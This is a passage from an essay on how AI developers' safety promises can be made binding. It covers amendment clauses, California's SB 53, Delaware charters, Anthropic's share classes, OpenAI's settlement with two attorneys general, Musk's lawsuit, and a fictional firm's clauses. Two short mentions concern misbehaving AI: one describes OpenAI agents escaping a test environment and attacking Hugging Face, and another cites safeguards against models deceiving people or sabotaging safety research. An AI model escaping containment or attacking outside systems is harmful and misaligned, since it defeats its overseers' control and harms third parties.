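Under the European arrangement, an official sees a change soon after it is made, can ask questions about it, and can impose fines that could hurt even a very large company. Californians depend on journalists and campaigners, who see the text later but can discuss it openly. None of the three arrangements requires a company to wait before a weaker framework takes effect.

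Ayobami would take the power to amend away from companies and have regulators set the thresholds and the required responses. Banks went through a similar change. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they designed their own scenarios for testing whether they could survive a downturn. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, banks still run their own models, but the Federal Reserve supplies the scenarios, so a bank that expects to fail can no longer choose a milder recession.

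### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026, five weeks after the Californian law took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

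OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, which it said required the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. It had found no long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the opinion of its internal experts, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

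Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Encode is not neutral, since a California Assembly analysis lists it among the bill's sponsors. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This seems the stronger objection, because it holds whichever reading is right. A developer that explains a term only when it releases the model in question has chosen its meaning after seeing the test results.

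The dispute also exposes a weakness in the 30-day rule. A company that modifies its framework must publish the new text and justify it, but it can avoid this by saying that it has only clarified the framework and nothing has changed. OpenAI's reading removed a requirement for this model, as an edit would have done.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no finding or penalty over the release has become public. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires companies to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

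California did sue OpenAI in November, over a different matter. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, although the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. Those older laws may be more useful to the state. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, whereas a breach of a framework under SB 53 leads only to a capped fine.

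In August, a year after lobbying against SB 53, OpenAI asked California to strengthen it. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) said tougher rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors. The additions quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* concern security and the monitoring of models during training and testing, and would not change the 30-day rule.

### Larkfield's amendment clause

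Larkfield's founders want stricter rules than California's. They plan their large training runs about nine months ahead, so they choose a 12-month wait. They reject a freeze, because they expect always to be preparing some large run. They add this paragraph to the commitment:

> Larkfield may strengthen this commitment at any time. A change that weakens or might weaken it takes effect only 12 months after Larkfield has published the old text, the new text, its reasons and the names of the directors who approved the change. The board must then approve the change again within 30 days, or the change lapses. Larkfield may skip the wait only if Tidewell confirms in writing that the change does not make the weights easier to steal. Replacing Tidewell, redefining a term or changing this paragraph counts as weakening the commitment.

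Suppose a rival announces a much larger model on 1 March 2027, and Larkfield's managers want to answer it with a run in December. If the board votes that day to lower the security standard to Level 3, the change cannot take effect until 1 March 2028, so the December run must meet Level 4 or wait.

The second vote stops a board from publishing a weaker version every year so that one is always ready to use. Without the last sentence, Larkfield could delete the amendment paragraph one day and the rest of the commitment the next, or leave the text unchanged and replace Tidewell with a friendlier assessor.

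If Tidewell goes out of business, the clause may prevent Larkfield from starting a large run for a year, although the founders could reduce this risk by naming a reserve assessor now. If the board ignored the clause and edited the page, everyone could see that it had broken its word, but nobody would have a clear right to make it restore the old text.

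## Putting a commitment into the corporate charter

Larkfield's board can ignore its amendment clause because the clause is on a web page that the board controls. The founders could instead put the promise into Larkfield's certificate of incorporation, which overrides the company's bylaws, policies and board decisions. Like most large American corporations, Larkfield is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law determines how hard the certificate is to change.

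### How a Delaware company changes its certificate

An ordinary amendment takes four steps:

1. The board passes a resolution that sets out the new text and recommends it. Shareholders cannot amend the certificate without the board.
2. Holders of a majority of all existing votes approve it. A shareholder who does not vote has in effect voted no.
3. If the change would damage the special rights of one class of shares, a majority of that class must approve it too.
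4. The company files the new text with the state.

Suppose a company has 100 million votes and shareholders usually cast 70 million of them. A charter amendment needs more than 50 million, or about 71 per cent of the votes cast. The charter can also require a supermajority. If it requires 80 million votes, an amendment will fail in a normal year even if everyone who votes supports it, and anyone with more than 20 million votes can block it alone. Shareholders can repeal the supermajority rule only by the same large vote, so they can't first remove it by simple majority and then amend the commitment.

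A company can still get around an entrenched clause if its certificate is carelessly drafted. Delaware courts have held that a class's right to veto an amendment doesn't cover a merger with the same effect unless the certificate explicitly includes mergers. A company can also convert into a corporation of another state, usually by a simple majority vote. The clause therefore has to name mergers and conversions as well as amendments.

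Entrenchment also doesn't make a vague clause more precise. A mission such as benefiting humanity constrains the board little more in a certificate than on a website. But Delaware law also lets a certificate forbid the board to do specific things, and the ban can depend on outside facts, including a named person's decision. A certificate could therefore include "No large run without Tidewell's confirmation." If the board was about to break the ban, a shareholder could ask a court to stop it.

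Old versions of a certificate stay on file with the state. Willison (2026) compared copies of Anthropic's certificates, which Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware and shared, and found that the company had reworded its purpose. In 2021 it promised to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later certificates say "for the long term benefit of humanity". The change is probably harmless, but it shows that a company can rewrite even its founding purpose if its directors and shareholders agree.

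### What public benefit status requires

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's commercial arm has been one since its 2025 restructuring. Directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' interests, the company's stated public benefit, and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. At least every two years, the company must report to its shareholders on how it has promoted the public benefit, but it doesn't have to publish the report.

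A commitment in the charter does more to permit directors to put safety ahead of profit than to require it. In an ordinary corporation, shareholders might sue a board that gave up profits for safety. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic can warn investors that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Its directors can then delay or abandon them with little legal risk. But they face only slightly more legal risk if they choose speed. A court will accept their decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgement would approve of it.

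Only shareholders can sue over the balance. Under section 367 of the Delaware corporation law, those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of a private company's shares. In a listed company, they need 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. A Reuters report carried by KSL put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, and 2 per cent of a private company worth that much would be $30 billion. Anthropic's flotation therefore made it much easier for a worried shareholder to sue, but it did not make the suit easier to win.

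The intended beneficiaries cannot sue, because the public benefit purpose does not give directors a legal duty to them. Without this rule, anyone alive could take Anthropic's board to court, since the company's stated beneficiary is humanity. Some might sue it for moving too fast and others for withholding a useful medicine. But the rule also means that only shareholders can enforce the company's commitment to everyone else.

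Public benefit corporation status has also become easier to drop. In 2020 Delaware legislators removed the requirement for a two-thirds shareholder vote to give it up, so an ordinary amendment is now enough unless the company's certificate sets a higher threshold. They wanted to make the form less daunting, and the change probably did attract some companies. But anyone who relies on the status alone, as xAI's early supporters did in Nevada, is relying on a promise that a board and a bare majority of shareholders can remove.

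### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic added its own protections and described the structure in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company sees no direct precedent for it among public companies.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No |
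| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9 per cent, at one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

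#### The trustees' share

Anthropic created its Class T stock in 2023, when it closed a funding round, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees at first elected one of five directors. The number they elected was to rise to three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees now elect four of seven directors.

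Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) adds that the trust can stop company decisions, but the trust's known powers are less direct. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, and they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They get advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. To stop one, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them.

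This works only if the trustees fill their seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that one of their four directors resigned in May 2026 and that they had not replaced him by 7 October. For about five months, the board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, even though the trust was entitled to choose a majority. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

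The trustees elect their own successors, for one-year terms. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four in office: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. TheZvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That seems fair, because the four know how to supervise an institution but none has made a career of AI safety.

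#### The founders' share

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If four of the seven want a particular director, all of the share's 50.1 per cent of the vote goes to that person, who wins even if every other shareholder objects. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. Class F disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

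Founders can keep this control while owning only a small share of the company. The holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company, and each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. Selling new shares to the public doesn't dilute the 50.1 per cent.

After Class F ends, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer who won one annual election could then replace only some of the directors. KSL also reports that if Class T ever passed to someone who did not share Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose.

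#### What the founders and trustees can do together

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust and the founders can together elect every director. Under Delaware's ordinary rules, they could also change the company's purpose or drop its public benefit status. The board, whose majority the trust elects, would propose the change, and the founders' 50.1 per cent would be enough to pass it. Public shareholders could not prevent this, though employees might if their limited Class E votes cover such a change.

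### Can founders and employees overrule the trustees?

TheZvi drew this conclusion from a close reading of the prospectus. Whether it is true depends on what "overrule" means.

The claim is false if it means that the founders and employees can use their votes to choose the trust's four directors. The cover of the prospectus excludes the election of those directors from the founders' 50.1 per cent of the vote, and Class E votes cover only limited matters.

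Amending the certificate to strip Class T of its powers would also be hard, because the change would harm that class and the trust, as its only holder, could veto it. The certificate in force before the company went public had much the same protection. Loops found that turning Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes.

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes "failsafe" provisions in the trust agreement that also let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities rise as the trust gains power, since Anthropic expected to have more experience by then and less need to experiment. Anthropic did not disclose these majorities. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that outsiders could not tell whether the trust was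 strong without knowing them, and loops notes that the agreement was still unpublished in early October.

TheZvi's claim makes sense as a description of this failsafe after the flotation. Its effect would then depend on whose votes count. Suppose, for illustration, that changing the trust takes 85 per cent of the general vote. The founders have 50.1 per cent, so they would need another 34.9 points from the 49.9 per cent in Class A, or about 70 per cent of the public's votes. If the trust agreement instead requires separate approval by the founders and the employees, the public has no say. Popular AI describes Class E as a vote on "specified protections", which suggests that Anthropic intends employees to be a check on such changes.

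On this reading, the founders cannot remove the trustees without employees' support, but employees own shares and may want the company to go faster. Employees can also have power without a special class of stock. When OpenAI's non-profit board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Although the board had the legal right to dismiss him, it took him back within days.

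### Foundations, golden shares and veto shares

Companies elsewhere have used similar arrangements for much longer. In Denmark, foundations control several of the largest companies. The brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 and left it his brewery, and it still has most of the votes in Carlsberg. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a little over a quarter of the drug maker Novo Nordisk and has about three-quarters of the votes. Such a foundation has no owners, and its board follows a charter. A public authority supervises the foundation and must approve changes to the charter.

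The economist Steen Thomsen and his colleagues at Copenhagen Business School have found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark keep their managers longer, borrow less and survive longer than comparable firms. Some of this may be selection, because founders rarely leave a failing company to a foundation. A company can also survive without keeping its promises. In 2007, Carlsberg's foundation relaxed its own rule about how much of the company it had to own so that Carlsberg could raise money for a huge takeover. In October 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation forced out the company's chairman and six other directors after disagreeing with them about how quickly to renew the board. The foundation clearly had power over the company, but it was using that power to deal with a commercial slump.

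A golden share gives its holder, usually a government that has privatised the company, a veto over a few named decisions. The holder can waive the veto, and a court can strike it down. Britain kept a golden share in the carmaker Jaguar that could block a takeover until the end of 1990, but waived it in 1989 so that Ford could buy the company. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA because it restricted the free movement of capital. Britain has kept its golden shares in the defence companies BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, where it still has an interest in using the veto.

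Some smaller firms have adapted the idea under the name of steward ownership. The people who run the company hold nearly all the votes, and a foundation holds a small stake with a veto over any sale or any change to the rules that protect the company's purpose. Ecosia, a German search engine that pays for tree planting, gave such a stake to the Purpose Foundation in 2018. A foundation in this role doesn't have to understand the business, because it only has to block a short list of actions. But firms have used this model for only about a decade, and most of them are too small to attract offers in the billions, so it has hardly faced a serious test.

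Like the Danish foundations, Anthropic's trust chooses directors, but it has no public supervisor. It is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no particular beneficiaries who could complain to a court if the trustees neglected that aim. The company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, according to the lawyers' account quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

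### Protection from investors, or control by insiders

Anthropic's structure arguably does what it is supposed to do. Safety work costs money now and may pay off later or never, and an ordinary listed company that delayed a model for months might face a shareholder revolt or a takeover bid. Neither could succeed at Anthropic, and investors knew this when they bought their shares, because the prospectus said that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. The arrangement may not even reduce their returns. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies listing with more than one class of shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of unusually promising companies can demand extra votes, so the votes may not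 be the cause.

On the other reading, Anthropic has mainly protected its founders from everyone else. They can always outvote the public on general matters, and the trust's agreement and appointments are largely private. Anthropic has also used an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the board committee that handles nominations and governance. If four founders and the trustees lost interest in safety, a court would probably find that their decisions met the loose balancing test.

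Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, worries about guardians who are too powerful. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it accepted an independent board whose members, Fried told Fortune, "could do whatever they wanted" and "couldn't easily be removed". Critics of Anthropic's trust mostly fear that it is too weak. Both complaints are about guardians who answer to nobody outside the company's own arrangements, but a failsafe that satisfies Fried makes the other critics more nervous.

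The evidence supports the first reading about investors and gives more weight to the second about the mission. Anthropic has entrenched the people who make decisions, but its scaling policy is not part of its certificate. In February 2026 the board could therefore drop the promise to pause while the trust, the public purpose and Class T stayed in place. The trustees could have objected through their directors, and may have agreed that the change was right. Either way, the share structure did not protect anyone who had relied on the old promise.

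### Larkfield's charter clause

Larkfield's founders decide to entrench the promise itself. They keep 60 per cent of the votes, so they can still pass the amendment easily, which may not be true after the next funding round. They print the whole commitment, including the rules for changing it, as a schedule to the certificate. They also create a single Class S share and give it to the Ostler Foundation, a fictional charity with no stake in any AI company:

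> Larkfield will not start a training run that breaks the commitment in Schedule A, and will not let any company it controls do so. Larkfield may weaken this article or Schedule A only after giving the notice that Schedule A requires, with the approval of holders of 80 per cent of all votes and the written consent of the holder of the Class S share. These conditions also apply to any amendment, merger, conversion or sale of assets that would have the same effect.

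The Class S share pays no dividends, elects no directors and cannot be sold. If Ostler closes, the share passes to a successor named in the certificate.

Suppose an investor offers Larkfield $5 billion on condition that it drops the article. The founders agree, and other shareholders bring total support to 90 per cent. Even after Larkfield publishes its reasons and waits 12 months, Ostler can refuse. Issuing new shares would dilute a founder's 21 per cent but wouldn't weaken Ostler's veto. Ostler also gains nothing from consenting unless somebody donates to it in return, which the founders should forbid in the certificate as well.

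This arrangement has drawbacks. Even a change that strengthens Schedule A now needs a shareholder vote, so the founders treat the schedule as a minimum and keep any stricter rules on the website. Ostler might refuse a sensible correction out of caution, or give way to a government that wants the run to go ahead, as Britain gave way over Jaguar. An 80 per cent rule can also leave Larkfield stuck with RAND's Level 4 if that turns out to be the wrong standard and too few shareholders vote.

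Enforcement improves because Ostler is a shareholder and could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most corporate disputes in the state, to stop a forbidden run before it starts. The minimum holding in section 367 would not prevent this, since it applies only to suits about balancing interests. But Ostler would need to find out about the run in time and be able to pay for lawyers. The people who could be harmed if a thief used Larkfield's weights own no shares, and the certificate gives them no right to sue.

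## Giving outsiders the right to enforce

If a thief used Larkfield's weights to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients would have a stake in the company's promise. But they could not have sued beforehand to enforce it, because they lacked standing, the legal right to bring a claim. American courts generally hear claims only from people who face a concrete injury of their own, or whom a statute, a contract or the law of trusts entitles to sue. A promise to benefit humanity gives no particular person that right, however clear its wording.

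Charities are a partial exception. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a non-profit. For OpenAI's non-profit, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorney general, who is elected in a state of about a million people, can therefore sue OpenAI on humanity's behalf. Anthropic is not a charity, and no attorney general has this role there.

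### What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended its non-profit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's Attorney General, began a review and worked with Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI changed the plan, and in October 2025 both officials conditionally agreed not to object to the new version. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent in the business, worth some $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

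The main terms come from Delaware's announcement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The business has the same mission as the non-profit and publishes the 2018 Charter | The mission is very broad |
| Safety decisions | The business's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | The directors decide what the mission requires |
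| Control | The non-profit appoints and can remove the business's directors | Only two of the non-profit's directors have to stay off the business's board |
| Safety committee | A committee of the non-profit can halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds | No term expressly lets it stop a training run |
| Observer | The committee's chair attends all the business's board meetings and receives the directors' information | The chair has no vote there |
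| Notice | California gets 21 days' notice before the non-profit agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for itself or a move out of the state | California has no veto |
| Meetings | Senior managers meet California officials every quarter, and members of the non-profit's board do so twice a year | Officials depend largely on what OpenAI tells them |

The rule on safety decisions is stronger than the balancing that ordinary public benefit law requires of directors, and OpenAI also had to put it in the business's certificate of incorporation. The coalition Not For Private Gain had opposed the original plan. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls this rule the most important of 20 concessions. The coalition still thought the restructuring went against OpenAI's charitable mission, but considered it a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

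Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control over OpenAI was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The non-profit's board arguably tried to when it fired Sam Altman in 2023, but he was soon reinstated. The new terms give the non-profit clearer powers but don't make its directors more willing to use them.

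The attorneys general may also have made OpenAI's promise to step aside for a safer rival slightly more enforceable. One of Delaware's conditions is that the business use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, and the Charter contains that promise. An attorney general could argue that OpenAI is therefore not free to abandon it. The argument would be difficult because a judge would still have to decide what the Charter means by "value-aligned".

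### How long the terms last

California's memorandum has no end date, and cancelling it requires written consent from both sides. But the terms on control last only as long as the non-profit keeps a special class of shares, and the non-profit's board decides whether to give them up. Doing so would probably count as a change of control, which would give Bonta or his successor 21 days to examine the plan, with experts paid for by the non-profit, and to go to court if necessary.

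If OpenAI broke a term, the Attorney General could take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The parties did not agree on any fine, deadline for correcting a breach or automatic consequence, so he would have to persuade a judge to order something. He kept his other powers, including his supervision of charitable assets. Delaware did not announce how long its terms would last or how it would deal with a breach.

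A state official who wants a large employer to stay might hesitate to punish it. In the memorandum, California emphasizes the thousands of jobs OpenAI has created there, and OpenAI agrees to keep its headquarters in the state. California still sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI used the settlement in court in an April 2026 filing about the remedies Elon Musk was seeking. OpenAI (2026) noted that Musk had once asked the judge to block its restructuring because the attorneys general might never approve it. By the time of the filing, both had agreed not to object. Musk's lawyer had already complained that the officials "cannot sanitize" OpenAI's conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). An enforcer who settles may get useful terms, but also gives the company an argument against anyone else who sues.

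### Musk's claim that the founding promises were binding

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. In August 2024 he sued the company, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman, claiming that they had persuaded him to donate by promising that OpenAI would remain an open, non-profit project. He argued that his donations and their promise created either a contract or a charitable trust, in which someone holds property that they must use for a stated charitable purpose.

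In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that Musk's contract argument relied on emails because there was no gift document with terms. In one exchange, Musk refused to keep funding OpenAI without a firm commitment to the non-profit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about it. The judge called the question of whether a trust existed a "toss-up" and refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. She also noted that California courts will enforce a condition on a gift if the document expressly requires the recipient to forfeit the gift for breaking it. Musk could have asked for such a clause before he first donated. He later dropped his claim of an implied contract and argued instead that OpenAI had unjustly kept the benefit of his donations.

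#### Who could sue

Gonzalez Rogers threw out a claim of self-dealing by OpenAI's directors because Musk no longer had any position there. Under California law, only the attorney general, people the attorney general authorises, and a charity's own directors, officers or members can bring that claim. Musk had asked for authorisation but received no answer.

But she let him sue over the trust as a donor. She explained in the same court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California until 1964. The state's Supreme Court then let people with a special interest in the trust, such as its trustees, sue as well, while trying to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public. A later court let a donor sue over a university chair that UCLA had failed to fill on the agreed terms.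 Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Musk had a similar interest, even though he had given his money through intermediaries.

This is one trial judge's reading of California law, but it suggests that a large donor can sometimes hold a charity to its founding purpose. It doesn't help people who relied on a charity's promises without donating, or anyone who relied on a for-profit company's promises.

#### When he had to sue

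The three-week trial of Musk's case against OpenAI ended in Oakland on 18 May 2026. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had split the case so that the court would consider remedies only if Musk first showed that OpenAI was liable. The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. They stopped there, at the first question on the verdict form, and never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was only advisory, but that Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

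Musk had three years to sue over the trust and two years over unjust enrichment, counting from when he knew or should have known what had happened. He said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. But OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm in 2019, and in 2020 Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured the company.

Time limits on lawsuits are a problem when a company changes gradually. OpenAI created a subsidiary, moved nearly all its staff and intellectual property into it, and then took Microsoft's money in several rounds. Someone who sued over the first step might have been told that the mission was intact, but waiting for the last step would have been too late. A promise avoids much of this problem if breaking it would be a specific event with a date, because everyone then knows when the time limit starts.

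Musk promised to appeal, though the judge suggested that he might struggle to win (Fortune, 2026). Because part of the case, including his antitrust claims, was still undecided, he asked her for a separate final judgment that he could appeal at once. By August she had not ruled on the request and he had not filed an appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the case. In July she had appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. An appeal that summer by Musk's company xAI was in a separate trade-secrets lawsuit.

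### Comparing possible enforcers

Musk had money and a strong motive to sue, but he was also a competitor. He started xAI in 2023, sued OpenAI the following year, and offered about $97 billion for OpenAI's assets in February 2025. Gonzalez Rogers observed that the offer undermined his claim that a transfer would cause irreparable harm. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. A judge or regulator has reason to be suspicious of a plaintiff with bad motives, even though the plaintiff may be right.

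A company that wants its promise enforced can choose somebody better.

| Enforcer | Legal route | Motive | Information | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Charity law, state statutes or a settlement | Public duty, politics and local jobs | Can demand documents | Court orders, and fines where a statute allows them |
| Named charity | A contract that gives it the right to sue | Its own mission, if it has no financial stake | Only what the contract provides | Whatever the contract provides |
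| Government agency | A purchasing contract | Security, but also a wish to use the model | Audits, if the contract allows them | Withholding payment or ending the contract |
| Customer | A sales contract | Reliable service at a good price | Usually little | Refunds, damages or leaving |
| Employee | An employment contract or whistleblower law | Conscience, set against salary and shares | The best of anyone | Usually a report to someone else who can act |
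| Rival that made the same promise | A contract between the companies | Very strong, but partly to slow a competitor | Little without a shared inspector | Court orders or damages |

Customers and employees can usually enforce a promise only if it is part of their own contract, and a statement on the company's website when they signed up is not enough. Agreements between rivals to limit what they build may break antitrust law. Employees often know about a breach first, but suing their employer could end their careers. A charity can sue without that risk but may not know about the breach, so a company could let its staff report breaches to the charity without punishment.

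Regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive promises without the company's permission, but they choose their own cases.

### What a third-party beneficiary clause must contain

A third-party beneficiary is someone outside a contract who has the right to enforce it. The parties must have intended to give that person this right, so benefiting from the contract is not enough. In 1974, for instance, California's Supreme Court ruled against unemployed residents of East Los Angeles who had sued companies that took government money to provide jobs there. The residents stood to gain from the contracts, but the court decided that the government had not meant to give them the right to sue.

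OpenAI's agreement with California has a similar limit. Its terms apply only to the Attorney General and OpenAI, so a member of the public who tried to enforce them would probably fail.

A workable clause needs several parts:

- A real contract, in which somebody gives the company something in return for its promise. A web page usually fails here.
- The beneficiary's name, with a successor in case it closes. "The public" is too vague.
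- A statement that the beneficiary may sue in its own name. Many commercial contracts have a standard paragraph that denies outsiders any rights, and the drafters must remove it or write an exception.
- A limit on changes. Otherwise, the two parties can often cancel the promise before the beneficiary has relied on it, much as Schelling's house buyer could be released by whoever had taken his bet.
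- Notice of the events that matter, and money for a lawyer.

Some company founders have used contracts like this to protect a mission after a sale, as with Ben & Jerry's independent board.

### Choosing a remedy

Money is a poor remedy for most broken safety promises. If Larkfield trained a model on badly protected computers and nobody stole it, a charity that sued would have lost nothing and might win only a dollar. The parties can agree on a sum in advance, but American courts refuse to enforce one that looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss, so a charity that loses nothing would struggle to justify $500 million.

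An injunction, a court order that forbids or requires an act, suits a promise not to start a training run. Specific performance, an order to do what a contract requires, would suit a promise to let an assessor in. Judges grant these orders when money would not be an adequate remedy, and the parties can state in the contract that they agree it would not be. Judges are more reluctant to supervise complicated work for years, so a promise not to start a particular run is easier to enforce than a promise to maintain excellent security.

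Courts can be too slow, however. Judge Gonzalez Rogers took about three months to decide Musk's request for an early order. Although she put the main claims on a faster schedule, the trial began about 20 months after he sued. To win the early order, Musk had to show that he was likely to succeed, that he would suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of hardship favoured him and that the public would benefit. A 100-day training run could be almost finished before a judge decided such a request.

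Arbitration, in which the parties agree to accept a private arbitrator's decision, can be much faster than a lawsuit. The parties can choose an arbitrator who understands computer security and require a decision within days. If the loser ignores the decision, the winner can ask a court to enforce it. Arbitration is usually private, which protects trade secrets but could also hide a breach from the public, so the contract should require the arbitrator to publish at least the result.

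### Why companies might refuse

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why a company might fear giving outsiders this right. He sought hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The case also made public Brockman's private notes, in which he worried about claiming to be committed to the non-profit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

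A narrow clause can avoid most of these problems. The company can name one or two enforcers and exclude anyone with a stake in a competitor. It can rule out damages and limit the remedy to stopping the forbidden act. An arbitrator can read confidential records without releasing them. California's courts have similarly let trustees, but not the general public, enforce charitable trusts.

A company's fear that the promise itself will turn out to be wrong is harder to answer. Good amendment rules give the company a lawful way to correct a mistake, but amending takes time, and in a real emergency the company might have to break its word and explain itself to an arbitrator. A company that refuses even a narrow clause, one that rules out damages and provides for a fast decision, may have good reasons, but outsiders should assume that it wants to stay free to change its mind.

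### Larkfield's enforcement clause

Larkfield's charter already gives the Ostler Foundation a veto over changes, and Ostler can sue as a shareholder. The founders now want a faster procedure and a second enforcer, in case Ostler loses its nerve. They choose the Halden Centre, a fictional charity for victims of computer crime. Larkfield signs a contract with Ostler, which agrees in return to pay for a yearly public report on the commitment:

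> Larkfield promises Ostler that it will keep the commitment in Schedule A. The Halden Centre is an intended beneficiary of this agreement and may enforce it in its own name, whether or not Ostler agrees. Larkfield will give both charities 30 days' written notice of any training run of more than 10²⁷ operations. If either objects, an independent arbitrator will rule within 14 days and publish the result. Larkfield will not start or continue the run until the arbitrator has ruled that it complies. The arbitrator may stop a run and order Larkfield to take its weights offline, but may not award damages. Larkfield will pay both charities' reasonable legal costs. Its staff may tell either charity about a suspected breach. The parties may weaken this agreement only by the procedure that the charter requires for weakening Schedule A.

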